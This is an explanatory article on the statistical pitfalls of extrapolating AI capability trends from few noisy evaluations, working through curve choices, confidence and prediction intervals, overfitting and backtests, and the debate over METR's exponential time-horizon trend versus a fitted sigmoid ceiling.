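# Extrapolating AI capability trends from few noisy evaluations: the statistical pitfalls

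## How capability scores become a trend line

Extrapolating AI capability trends means testing existing AI models, fitting a curve to their scores, and extending the curve to future models. The scores come from capability evaluations, which test models on a fixed set of tasks, such as fixing bugs in a program or answering graduate physics questions. Forecasters use the extended curve to estimate when models will be able to do work they can't do today. Companies and governments can use it to plan when safeguards need to be ready.

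A trend line may rest on a dozen points or fewer, because few companies train the strongest models, each releases only a few a year, and a careful evaluation of one model can take a week or two. Each point is also noisy, because a model's score depends partly on which tasks the evaluators happened to pick and on chance in each attempt. Statistics has standard tools for small samples and noisy measurements, and they are enough to follow most disputes about AI trend lines.

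### From task results to a score

Evaluators usually reduce each model's passes and failures to a single score, then plot the scores, one point per model, and fit a curve to them.

The most obvious capability score, the percentage of tasks solved, is a poor scale for forecasting. Because it cannot rise above 100%, it flattens as the task suite (the set of tasks) nears saturation, when the best models solve nearly every task and the suite no longer separates them. Models may still be improving as fast as before even when their scores stop rising.

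One remedy is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success, p, to task length, t, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, write as

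p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The same curve also gives the 80% horizon. σ(z) reaches 0.8 at z = 1.39, so if β is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth of its length.

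Another remedy, which doesn't need human completion times, is to merge many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this by assuming that model m's score on benchmark b is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. It estimates every C, D and α together from a large table of published scores. This resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. The research group Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

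A scale like this has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues have to choose both by convention. They also convert their scale to time horizons with an exponential formula, so linear growth on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. If one person calls progress "linear" and another calls it "exponential", they may therefore be describing the same trend in different units.

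Choices made in scoring the models affect the trend. Suppose a new model succeeds 55% of the time on tasks where its predecessor managed 50%, a gain of 0.2 in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and gains the same amount at every other task length. If β, the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles, is 0.5, the horizon grows by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 doublings, or about a third. If β is 0.05, meaning that task length hardly affects the model's success, the same gain multiplies the horizon by sixteen. For this reason, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), an analysis of how workers rate AI output on labour-market tasks, prefers to measure progress by the change in success rates rather than by doubling times.

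### The curves

For the horizontal axis, analysts choose release date, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) or training loss (the size of the model's errors at predicting text). Release date is the easiest to use because future dates are already known. But it combines the effects of bigger budgets, better algorithms and everything else that improved over the same years, and a forecast based on it assumes that this mixture will keep producing the same trend. Plotting scores against compute separates out one cause, but forecasting scores for 2028 then requires forecasting how much compute developers will use by then. Plotting them against loss also requires predicting loss from that compute.

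In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time and x is an input such as compute. The other letters are parameters, which are numbers estimated by fitting the formula to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Scale on which it looks straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + b·t | 2 | Ordinary axes |
| Exponential | y = a·2^(t/d) | 2 | Logarithmic y, ordinary t |
| Power law | y = a·x^b | 2 | Both axes logarithmic |
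| Logistic (sigmoid) | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | 3, or 2 if the ceiling L is known | log(y / (L − y)) against t |
| Superexponential: hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | 2 | 1/y against t |
| Superexponential: quadratic exponent | y = 2^(a + b·t + c·t²), with c above 0 | 3 | None in common use |

A linear trend adds the same amount every year, while an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year, with doubling time d. Power laws are mostly used when the horizontal axis is compute. If the exponent b is 0.3, ten times the compute about doubles the score. When compute grows exponentially over time, a power law in compute becomes an exponential trend in time. With b at 0.3 and compute doubling every six months, the score doubles every 6 / 0.3 = 20 months.

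The early part of a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. The curve rises almost exponentially at first, reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, and then levels off. At a score y, with a ceiling of L, it falls short of the pure exponential by a fraction y/L. The gap is therefore 10% at a tenth of the ceiling, and even at the inflection point the logistic curve is only one doubling below the exponential it initially followed. If single scores scatter by half a doubling, as in the example that follows, the scatter hides a 10% gap.

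On a superexponential trend, the doubling time shrinks. In the hyperbolic version, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve goes to infinity at date T. A curve can also go to infinity at a finite date when its doubling time shrinks more slowly. If the current doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Nobody expects a measured score to become infinite, so anyone using such a curve has to decide where it stops applying.

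### Fitting a line to six models

Six hypothetical models illustrate how the fitting works. Developers release them at even intervals over one year, and evaluators record each score as the number of doublings above a starting level. Doublings are base-2 logarithms, so a straight line through these scores represents an exponential trend.

| Release date (years) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
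| Score (doublings) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Fitted line | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Residual | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

A residual is the gap between an observed score and the fitted curve. Least squares, the commonest fitting method, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. For a straight line the best slope has a formula. With x now standing for the release date and a bar marking an average,

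slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 2.10 / 0.70 = 3.0 doublings a year,

which is a doubling time of four months. The squared residuals add up to 1.00. Dividing by four (six points less the two parameters already estimated) and taking the square root gives a typical scatter around the line of 0.5 doublings, a factor of about 1.4.

Maximum likelihood, the other main method, picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, it gives the same results as least squares when the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Passes and failures don't follow one, so analysts normally use maximum likelihood to fit a success curve to individual task results and least squares to fit the trend through the finished scores.

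People often report the quality of a fit as R², the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for. The squared deviations of the six scores, measured in doublings, total 7.30 around their average and 1.00 around the line, so R² is 1 − 1.00/7.30 = 0.86. This is weak evidence that the line fits well. NIST warns that a high R² does not guarantee a good fit and recommends checking plots of the residuals for leftover patterns, though six points are too few to show much of a pattern. Ho and colleagues add that very high correlations are easy to get with few data points; a line through two points always has an R² of 1. R² also rises when the data cover a longer period. If the six models were spread over five years, with the same yearly growth and the same scatter, R² would rise from 0.86 to 0.99, although the individual scores would be no more precise.

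### Past the last model

A slope of 3.0 is only the best estimate. Another six models from the same underlying trend, with different luck, would have given another slope. The 95% confidence interval expresses this: it is a range from a method that covers the true slope in 95% of repeated uses. For a straight line it is

3.0 ± 2.776 × 0.5 / √0.70 = 3.0 ± 1.66,

or about 1.3 to 4.7 doublings a year. In doubling times that is anything from nine months (12 / 1.34) down to 2.6 months (12 / 4.66). The multiplier 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution. With hundreds of points it would be 1.96, and the difference is a surcharge for having estimated the scatter itself from so little.

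Doubling the period covered would narrow the interval more than doubling the number of models. The 0.70 under the root measures how far the release dates lie from their average, and NIST points out that the slope's variance falls as that spread grows. Twelve models in the same year would narrow the interval to ±1.02 doublings a year, while the original six spread over two years would narrow it to ±0.83. The slope would be most precise with half the models at the start of the period and half at the end, but data from only two dates can't show whether the path between them was straight. Developers set the release dates, so analysts can't choose the spacing anyway.

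The bootstrap produces such intervals without a formula. The analyst draws six models at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and refits the line. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes serves as the interval. About a third of these samples omit the newest model, so the results show how much one release can matter. Where tasks come in families of similar problems, a hierarchical bootstrap resamples families first, then tasks within them, then repeated attempts at each task, so that the interval also reflects random variation in the scores. No bootstrap can account for a future change in the trend, because it only reuses existing data.

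A forecast of a particular future model needs a prediction interval. This is wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date, since a new model will scatter around the trend just as the old ones did. The formula in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, part of an online statistics course, is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²),

where t is now the multiplier (2.776 here), s is the scatter, n is the number of models and x is the date of the forecast. Each term under the root stands for a separate source of error. The 1 is the new model's own scatter, 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height, and the fraction is the uncertainty about its slope, which grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. Two years past the last model, x is 3.0 and lies 2.5 years from the average date of 0.5:

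2.776 × 0.5 × √(1 + 0.17 + 6.25/0.70) = 2.776 × 0.5 × √10.10 = 4.41 doublings.

| Date of the forecast | Sum under the root | Half-width of 95% interval (doublings) | As a factor in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 1.17 | 1.50 | 2.8 |
| At the last model | 1.52 | 1.71 | 3.3 |
| One year later | 4.38 | 2.91 | 7.5 |
| Two years later | 10.10 | 4.41 | 21 |

If the fitted line gives a time horizon of one hour for the last model, six further doublings put the central forecast two years later at 64 hours. The interval runs from about 3 hours, an afternoon's work, to about 1,360 hours, most of a working year. When interpolating near the middle of the observed dates, most of the error comes from the new model's own scatter around the line. But when extrapolating two years past the last model, uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the forecast's variance,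 so measuring the newest model more carefully would do little to improve the forecast.

Even a factor of 21 understates the uncertainty. Penn State's conditions for using the formula require, among other things, that the errors are independent and normal, that the relation is a straight line, and that the date lies within the range of the data. A forecast two years ahead breaks the last condition. The interval therefore covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the trend were certain to stay exponential at a constant rate.

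Fitting the same six scores with the quadratic exponent from the table of curves, which has one more parameter, shows how much that allowance might matter. Least squares gives 0.27 + 0.99x + 2.01x² doublings. Within the observed year, this curve stays within 0.27 doublings of the straight line, and a plot of the six points would not help anyone choose between them. Two years past the last model, the curve is 12.3 doublings higher than the line, a factor of about 5,000, and far outside the line's prediction interval.

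### Fit to old data and fit to new data

The curved version also has the higher R², 0.90 against 0.86. The straight line is the special case in which the coefficient on x² is zero, so adding that parameter can't make the fit worse. Comparing R² therefore can't show that the simpler of two such curves is better.

Held-out data make for a fairer contest. The analyst keeps some observations out of the fitting and uses them only to test the result. When the held-out observations are the most recent ones, the exercise is a backtest: fit a curve to the early data, then check it against later data already in hand. With the six models, fit both curves to the first four and try to predict the last two:

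| Curve fitted to the first four models | R² on those four | Miss on the fifth model (doublings) | Miss on the sixth (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic exponent | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The curve with the nearly perfect fit overshoots the sixth model by a factor of about 20. With three parameters and only four points, it fit the scatter as if it were trend, which statisticians call overfitting. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* states that the size of the residuals does not reliably indicate how large the forecast errors will be, and that only data left out of the fitting can show this. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a checklist of 32 principles for forecasters, advises against using R² at all.

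The straight line did best in this backtest because the six scores were invented to scatter around a straight line. With real scores, nobody knows beforehand which curve is right, and two held-out models give a tiny sample of errors. The backtest also covered only the next five months. A curve that predicts those months well can still fail at two years, and a one-year record is too short for a two-year backtest.

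### Where people part

A straight line and a quadratic exponent both fit the six scores, but their forecasts differ by a factor of five thousand. The early part of a logistic curve would fit about as well. The choice of curve therefore has to depend partly on something other than fit, such as a theory of what drives progress, a longer record, or a preference for fewer parameters.

Every curve in the table is smooth, but some abilities may appear suddenly. An ability is called emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. If every model so far scores zero on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps happen in the models or result from how the tests are scored.

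The width of every interval above, measured in doublings, is proportional to the scatter of the points. If the scatter were 0.25 doublings instead of 0.5, the factor of 21 would be 4.6, and if it were one doubling, the factor would be about 450.

A forecaster who thinks progress recently sped up will want to fit only the newest models, but that makes the estimate less precise. If the six models are split into an early three and a late three, each line has only one degree of freedom left, and the multiplier in the interval formula rises from 2.776 to 12.7.

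## The case for extending a simple exponential trend

Forecasters who extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale assume that capability will keep growing by the same factor every year. The best-known argument for this comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They chose a simple exponential because it fitted well and they had too few models to justify a more complex curve.

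### From two seconds to two hours

The 170 tasks in the study come in three groups. Ninety-seven are software tasks from a suite called HCAST, and take a skilled person from one minute to 30 hours. Seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each eight hours long. The remaining 66 are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. METR's staff wrote these because GPT-3 fails essentially every HCAST task, and a model that scores zero has no measurable horizon.

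To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and had its own employees do the shortest ones. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks instead of measuring them. They note that counting only successes probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

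The later version of the paper covers 12 models that were among the best of their day, from GPT-2 (2019) to o3 (April 2025), with about eight attempts per task. GPT-2 could not run the longer tasks, so the researchers scored it zero on them. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve of success against task length and read off the 50% horizon. The fit included a penalty term that METR (2026) later described as a mistake. They then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date by ordinary least squares.

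The horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. The fitted doubling time is 207 days, and R² is at least 0.96 across the variants of data and method that the researchers tried. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, comes from 10,000 bootstrap samples of task families, tasks and attempts. Every sample uses the same 12 models, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from which models happened to exist. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter but double at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

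Linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 110 minutes for o3 four months later, a larger gain than in all the years before, and a line that adds the same number of minutes every year cannot match that. A hyperbola that grew 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3 would have to reach infinity less than a day after o3's release.

### Month-long tasks around 2030

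Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. Their first version gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching that horizon. Adding o3 to the data moved the central estimate from late 2029 to mid-2029. Extrapolating from o3's own horizon of 110 minutes, which is well above the fitted line, gives the end of 2028.

To test how robust the forecast date was, the researchers perturbed the data 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, varied the weight given to similar tasks, and multiplied the human times by random errors. The combined interval stayed about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward to around 2027, but that estimate rests on seven models. The researchers state that none of these intervals allows for a future change in the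 trend or for differences between their tasks and real work, which together account for most of their uncertainty.

METR also tested the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public software projects. Time horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that inaccurate estimates of human completion times explain the difference. SWE-bench's annotators guessed how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, but four fixes labelled as under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If easy tasks take longer than their labels indicate, the labels lead to underestimates of weaker models' horizons and overestimates of the growth rate.

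The researchers also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models' success rates were about eight percentage points lower for each additional messiness feature. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. This is only partly reassuring, because no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

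A one-month horizon is also far beyond the tasks anyone has tested. Thomas Kwa, the study's first author, warned in a January 2026 note for METR that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". Most month-long human projects involve collaboration, but every task in the suite is self-contained, so different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

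### Why only two parameters

Kwa and colleagues argue that, with 12 models and an R² this high from two parameters, a richer curve would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. The quadratic exponent overfit in the six-model example. A superexponential's fit to the old data is no reason to prefer it, because an adjustable rate of speed-up would let it fit at least as well as the exponential.

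They also object to the logistic curve, but for a different reason, that nobody can estimate its ceiling before growth slows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of estimates, adds that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. If the ceiling were ten times o3's horizon, or about 18 hours, o3's horizon would be only 10% below the pure exponential. With a ceiling of 180 hours, the gap would be 1%. The error bars on a single model have typically been a factor of two in each direction, so the 2025 data could not distinguish these ceilings from each other or from no ceiling at all.

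This also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling. Parsimony is a good reason to leave an unmeasurable parameter out of the formula, but not to expect growth to last. The exponential fits better than the linear and hyperbolic curves the researchers tried, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task data, found three other trajectory shapes that fit as well as the exponential.

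Kwa's note gives an example of the uncertainty an extra parameter can add. The AI Futures timelines model, a forecast of AI progress, includes a parameter for how quickly the doublings speed up. There is little data on this parameter, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the model's first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050. A simple exponential avoids this problem by assuming the doublings don't speed up at all, which is also a guess but is easy to state and check.

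METR's researchers expect the trend to change, but they left the causes of that change out of their curve because they had no good way to quantify them. They expect training aimed at long sequences of actions, and eventually AI's own contribution to AI research, to speed the trend up. They expect limits on computing power to slow it somewhat, since developers increased training compute at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025 and may not be able to repeat that. They also argue that the exponential must eventually fail if AI comes to match human experts at every task, because AI's time horizon would then be infinite.

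### Other domains and missing plateaus

A trend found in software tasks may not hold elsewhere, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR had to measure by a different method, doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains.

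The data behind this are rougher than in the original study. Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a model's horizon and the steepness β of its success curve, so METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own tasks. This shortcut produced too steep a trend on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where METR had better data for comparison. METR also dropped video understanding from the main analysis because a video's length barely predicted how hard its questions were. It acknowledges that people may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would keep domains with slow progress out of the sample.

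Even at face value, the results support a shared exponential shape much more strongly than a shared growth rate. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than software's is 5.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in under two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but would take more than nine years at Tesla's rate.

People who favor extending the trend can also point to apparent plateaus that ended. In the first version of the METR study, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 8.6 minutes, and GPT-4o, released six months later, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 16 minutes. The apparent plateau ended in December 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes.

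Expectations of a sudden jump have also failed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that there had been fairly compelling arguments that much larger training runs could produce eight-hour horizons by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days over the long run, so progress was faster than the old trend but included no very large jump.

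These cases favour a straight line over a flat one or a sudden jump, but they give less support to the particular line METR drew in 2025, which has been too slow. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in a January forecast, but already thought that much too conservative by March, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, if the 2025 line were correct, errors should fall on both sides of it.

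### The slope and the level

METR is much more confident in the slope of its trend line than in the height of any point on it, because its estimates for different models share errors. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model that attempts them looks better than it should. To the extent that all horizons are too long by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic scale shifts up but keeps the same slope.

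A forecast depends far more on the slope of the trend than on its starting point. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a one-month horizon was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away, using o1's 39-minute horizon and an earlier estimate of 218 days per doubling. The date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

Most of the limits in Kwa's January 2026 note concern how long a model's time horizon is, rather than how fast horizons grow. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa has no idea whether the true figure is nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Different conventions for timing how long people take on the tasks could shift every horizon by more than 25%. A horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to other work;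 Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. People can't hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because the model fails half the time at that length and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole original suite contains.

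The note also addresses critics who wanted a more flexible success curve for each model. The current curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can make it shallower and thereby lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. Kwa agrees that a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, would be better. METR had not used one for four reasons: the 80% horizon began as a side check, METR wanted a method that readers could easily follow, there were too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and reproducing the analysis already takes some 300,000 fits. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since fitted splines to 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

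Other critics object to the data. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, objects to contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks are between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. Kwa concedes much of this, acknowledging that the suite had too few tasks over two hours and that there was too little data for some secondary analyses. METR has since enlarged the suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) continues the measurements.

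However, Kwa thinks these faults matter little for the long-run slope, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. An error that grew steadily with task length and reached a factor of two for the longest tasks would change the slope by less than 8%. Kwa also writes that GPT-2's horizon could be 0.5 or 3 seconds and the slope would be similar. This is a little generous, because the first and last models alone would give a doubling time of 165 days with the 0.5-second horizon and 203 days with the 3-second one, although the models in between dampen the effect.

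The defence is weaker for recent acceleration. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, points out that most of the longer tasks have only estimates of how long humans take. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, doubling every three and a half months. If the estimates doubled the newest models' horizons but left earlier ones correct, horizons really grew threefold, doubling in nearly six months, which is close to the old trend.

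An outside check, the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the distinction between slope and level. When the uncertainty in the human times was carried through to the final results, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Testing whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks would require more data from METR. If they did, the long tasks would look too short, and the measured growth would be slower than the true growth.

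## The case that few data points cannot settle the curve's shape

METR left a ceiling out of its trend line because it had no good way to estimate one. Critics go further and argue that scores from a dozen or so models can't show whether growth is steady, speeding up or about to level off. Curves of all three kinds can fit the existing scores equally well and still give forecasts that differ by years.

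### How a ceiling stays hidden

A logistic curve can be written h = K / (1 + e^(−kt)), where h is the time horizon, K is the ceiling and t is time counted from the inflection point. Long before that point e^(−kt) is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(kt). Dividing one by the other gives

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(kt)) = 1 − h/K.

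The growth rate falls from k to k(1 − h/K), so the doubling time lengthens as the curve nears its ceiling.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Ratio to the matching exponential | Gap in doublings | Doubling time, as a multiple of the early one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 50% (inflection point) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 3.3 | 10 |

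METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and even at the inflection point the gap is no larger than that. Errors that all models share can't hide a bend, but a slowdown would show in the newest model's score, which depends more than any other on the few long tasks at the end of the suite and on the analyst's modelling choices.

In practice the gap is smaller than in the table. Nobody knows the matching exponential, so analysts fit one to the same scores, which hides much of the bend. Suppose developers release five models six months apart, their horizons lie exactly on a logistic curve with no noise, and the last model is at the inflection point.

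| Months since the first model | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon (% of the ceiling) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 98.2 |
| Exponential fitted to the first five | 2.0 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 24.6 | 57.0 | 1,630 |

The exponential fits every model to within 14%, with an R² of 0.99 on the logarithmic scale, but two years after the last model it is too high by a factor of 17. The fitted line is too high at both ends of the data and too low in the middle, but scatter of half a doubling would hide this pattern in the residuals.

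Estimating the ceiling from the slowdown is harder still. If h is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the current growth rate divided by the early one, then r = 1 − h/K, so K = h / (1 − r). A growth rate at 90% of its early value implies a ceiling ten times the current level, and one at 95% implies twenty times. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. An error that size in the current growth rate could make a true r of 0.9 look like anything from 0.73 to 1.1. The implied ceiling would then range from under four times the current level to no ceiling at all.

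METR warns about this instability when it explains why it doesn't fit a logistic curve. A more basic reason it gives is that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. Horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, so r is greater than 1, which is impossible for a logistic curve.

### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's three parameters to minimise the squared error in the time horizons, measured in minutes, whereas METR minimises the squared error in their logarithms.

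They also fitted a second kind of model, in which a horizon is the product of a base model's capability and the extra capability it gains from training to reason step by step. They tried three shapes for the two components and compared all the fits by mean squared error on the AI models used for fitting.

| Curve | What the fitting optimised | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
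| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoid | Likelihood of task results | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | Likelihood of task results | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | Likelihood of task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid's error is less than a tenth of METR's, but most of that advantage comes from measuring error in raw minutes. A curve could give GPT-2 a horizon of one minute, 30 times too long, and add less than 1 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would add 299, and the sigmoid's total over all 15 models is only about 410. This method therefore fits the curve mostly to the 2025 models and gives almost no weight to the first four years.

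A sigmoid with the same inflection point, refitted to METR's published horizons, matches the early models poorly. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds, where METR measured 5.4 minutes, and misses GPT-2's by a factor of more than a thousand. These errors add almost nothing to the total squared error in minutes, but they would rule the curve out if the fit were judged on a logarithmic scale.

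The table also puts METR's exponential at a disadvantage, because it was the only curve fitted to logarithms and then scored in minutes. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes has a mean squared error of about 73 on the same models. The sigmoid still fits better, with one more parameter, but its lead shrinks from a factor of twelve to less than three. The last row is another sign that these errors don't show which shape is best. The product of two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a limiting case, in which reasoning contributes nothing, so a fit that minimized squared error in minutes could do at least as well. Its error is eight times larger because it was fitted to a different objective.

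Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fits optimise different quantities, note that their own models have more parameters, and say they do not aim for a rigorous forecast. They regard continued exponential growth as plausible and offer the sigmoid to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. *Position*, a later version in the ICML 2026 programme, makes the same disclaimer under the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

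### What happened to the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes. The refit gives 214, so both estimates put the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

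METR had already published a higher score, an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That model is not among the 15. Without it, growth in 2025 does seem to slow. The doubling time for horizons was about 105 days between o1 and o3, and about 247 days between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Adding this one model lowers the second figure to about 137 days, and the same fit in minutes then places the inflection point somewhere after the last model. But the Opus 4.5 score was poorly measured and could not have ruled out a ceiling of 206 minutes, because its interval started at 110.

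METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page in February 2026. In March, after removing the mistaken penalty term from its fits, it put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. By then METR had moved to a larger task suite, which also raised the scores of some older models, including GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. If the June 2025 level is taken from the new scores, the ceiling rises to about five and a half hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than twice that, although its interval starts slightly below it, at 5.3 hours. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, still above both versions of the ceiling. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

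Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) ranks the Wharton sigmoid first among mistimed predictions of a plateau, ahead of official forecasts that solar power would soon stop accelerating and UN projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. According to the essay, the fact that every exponential eventually ends is no reason to expect it to end just when someone fits a curve.

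The criticism of the sigmoid's ceiling is fair, but the long-run exponential predicted Opus 4.6's time horizon just as badly. For February 2026, the refitted sigmoid gives a little over three hours. METR's 2025 trend line, which has a doubling time of 207 days and reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2029, gives a little under three. The two predictions were still close together, and the measured horizon was about four times as long as either. Only the exponential can later reach a horizon of 12 or 27 hours, because the sigmoid has a ceiling of three and a half hours.

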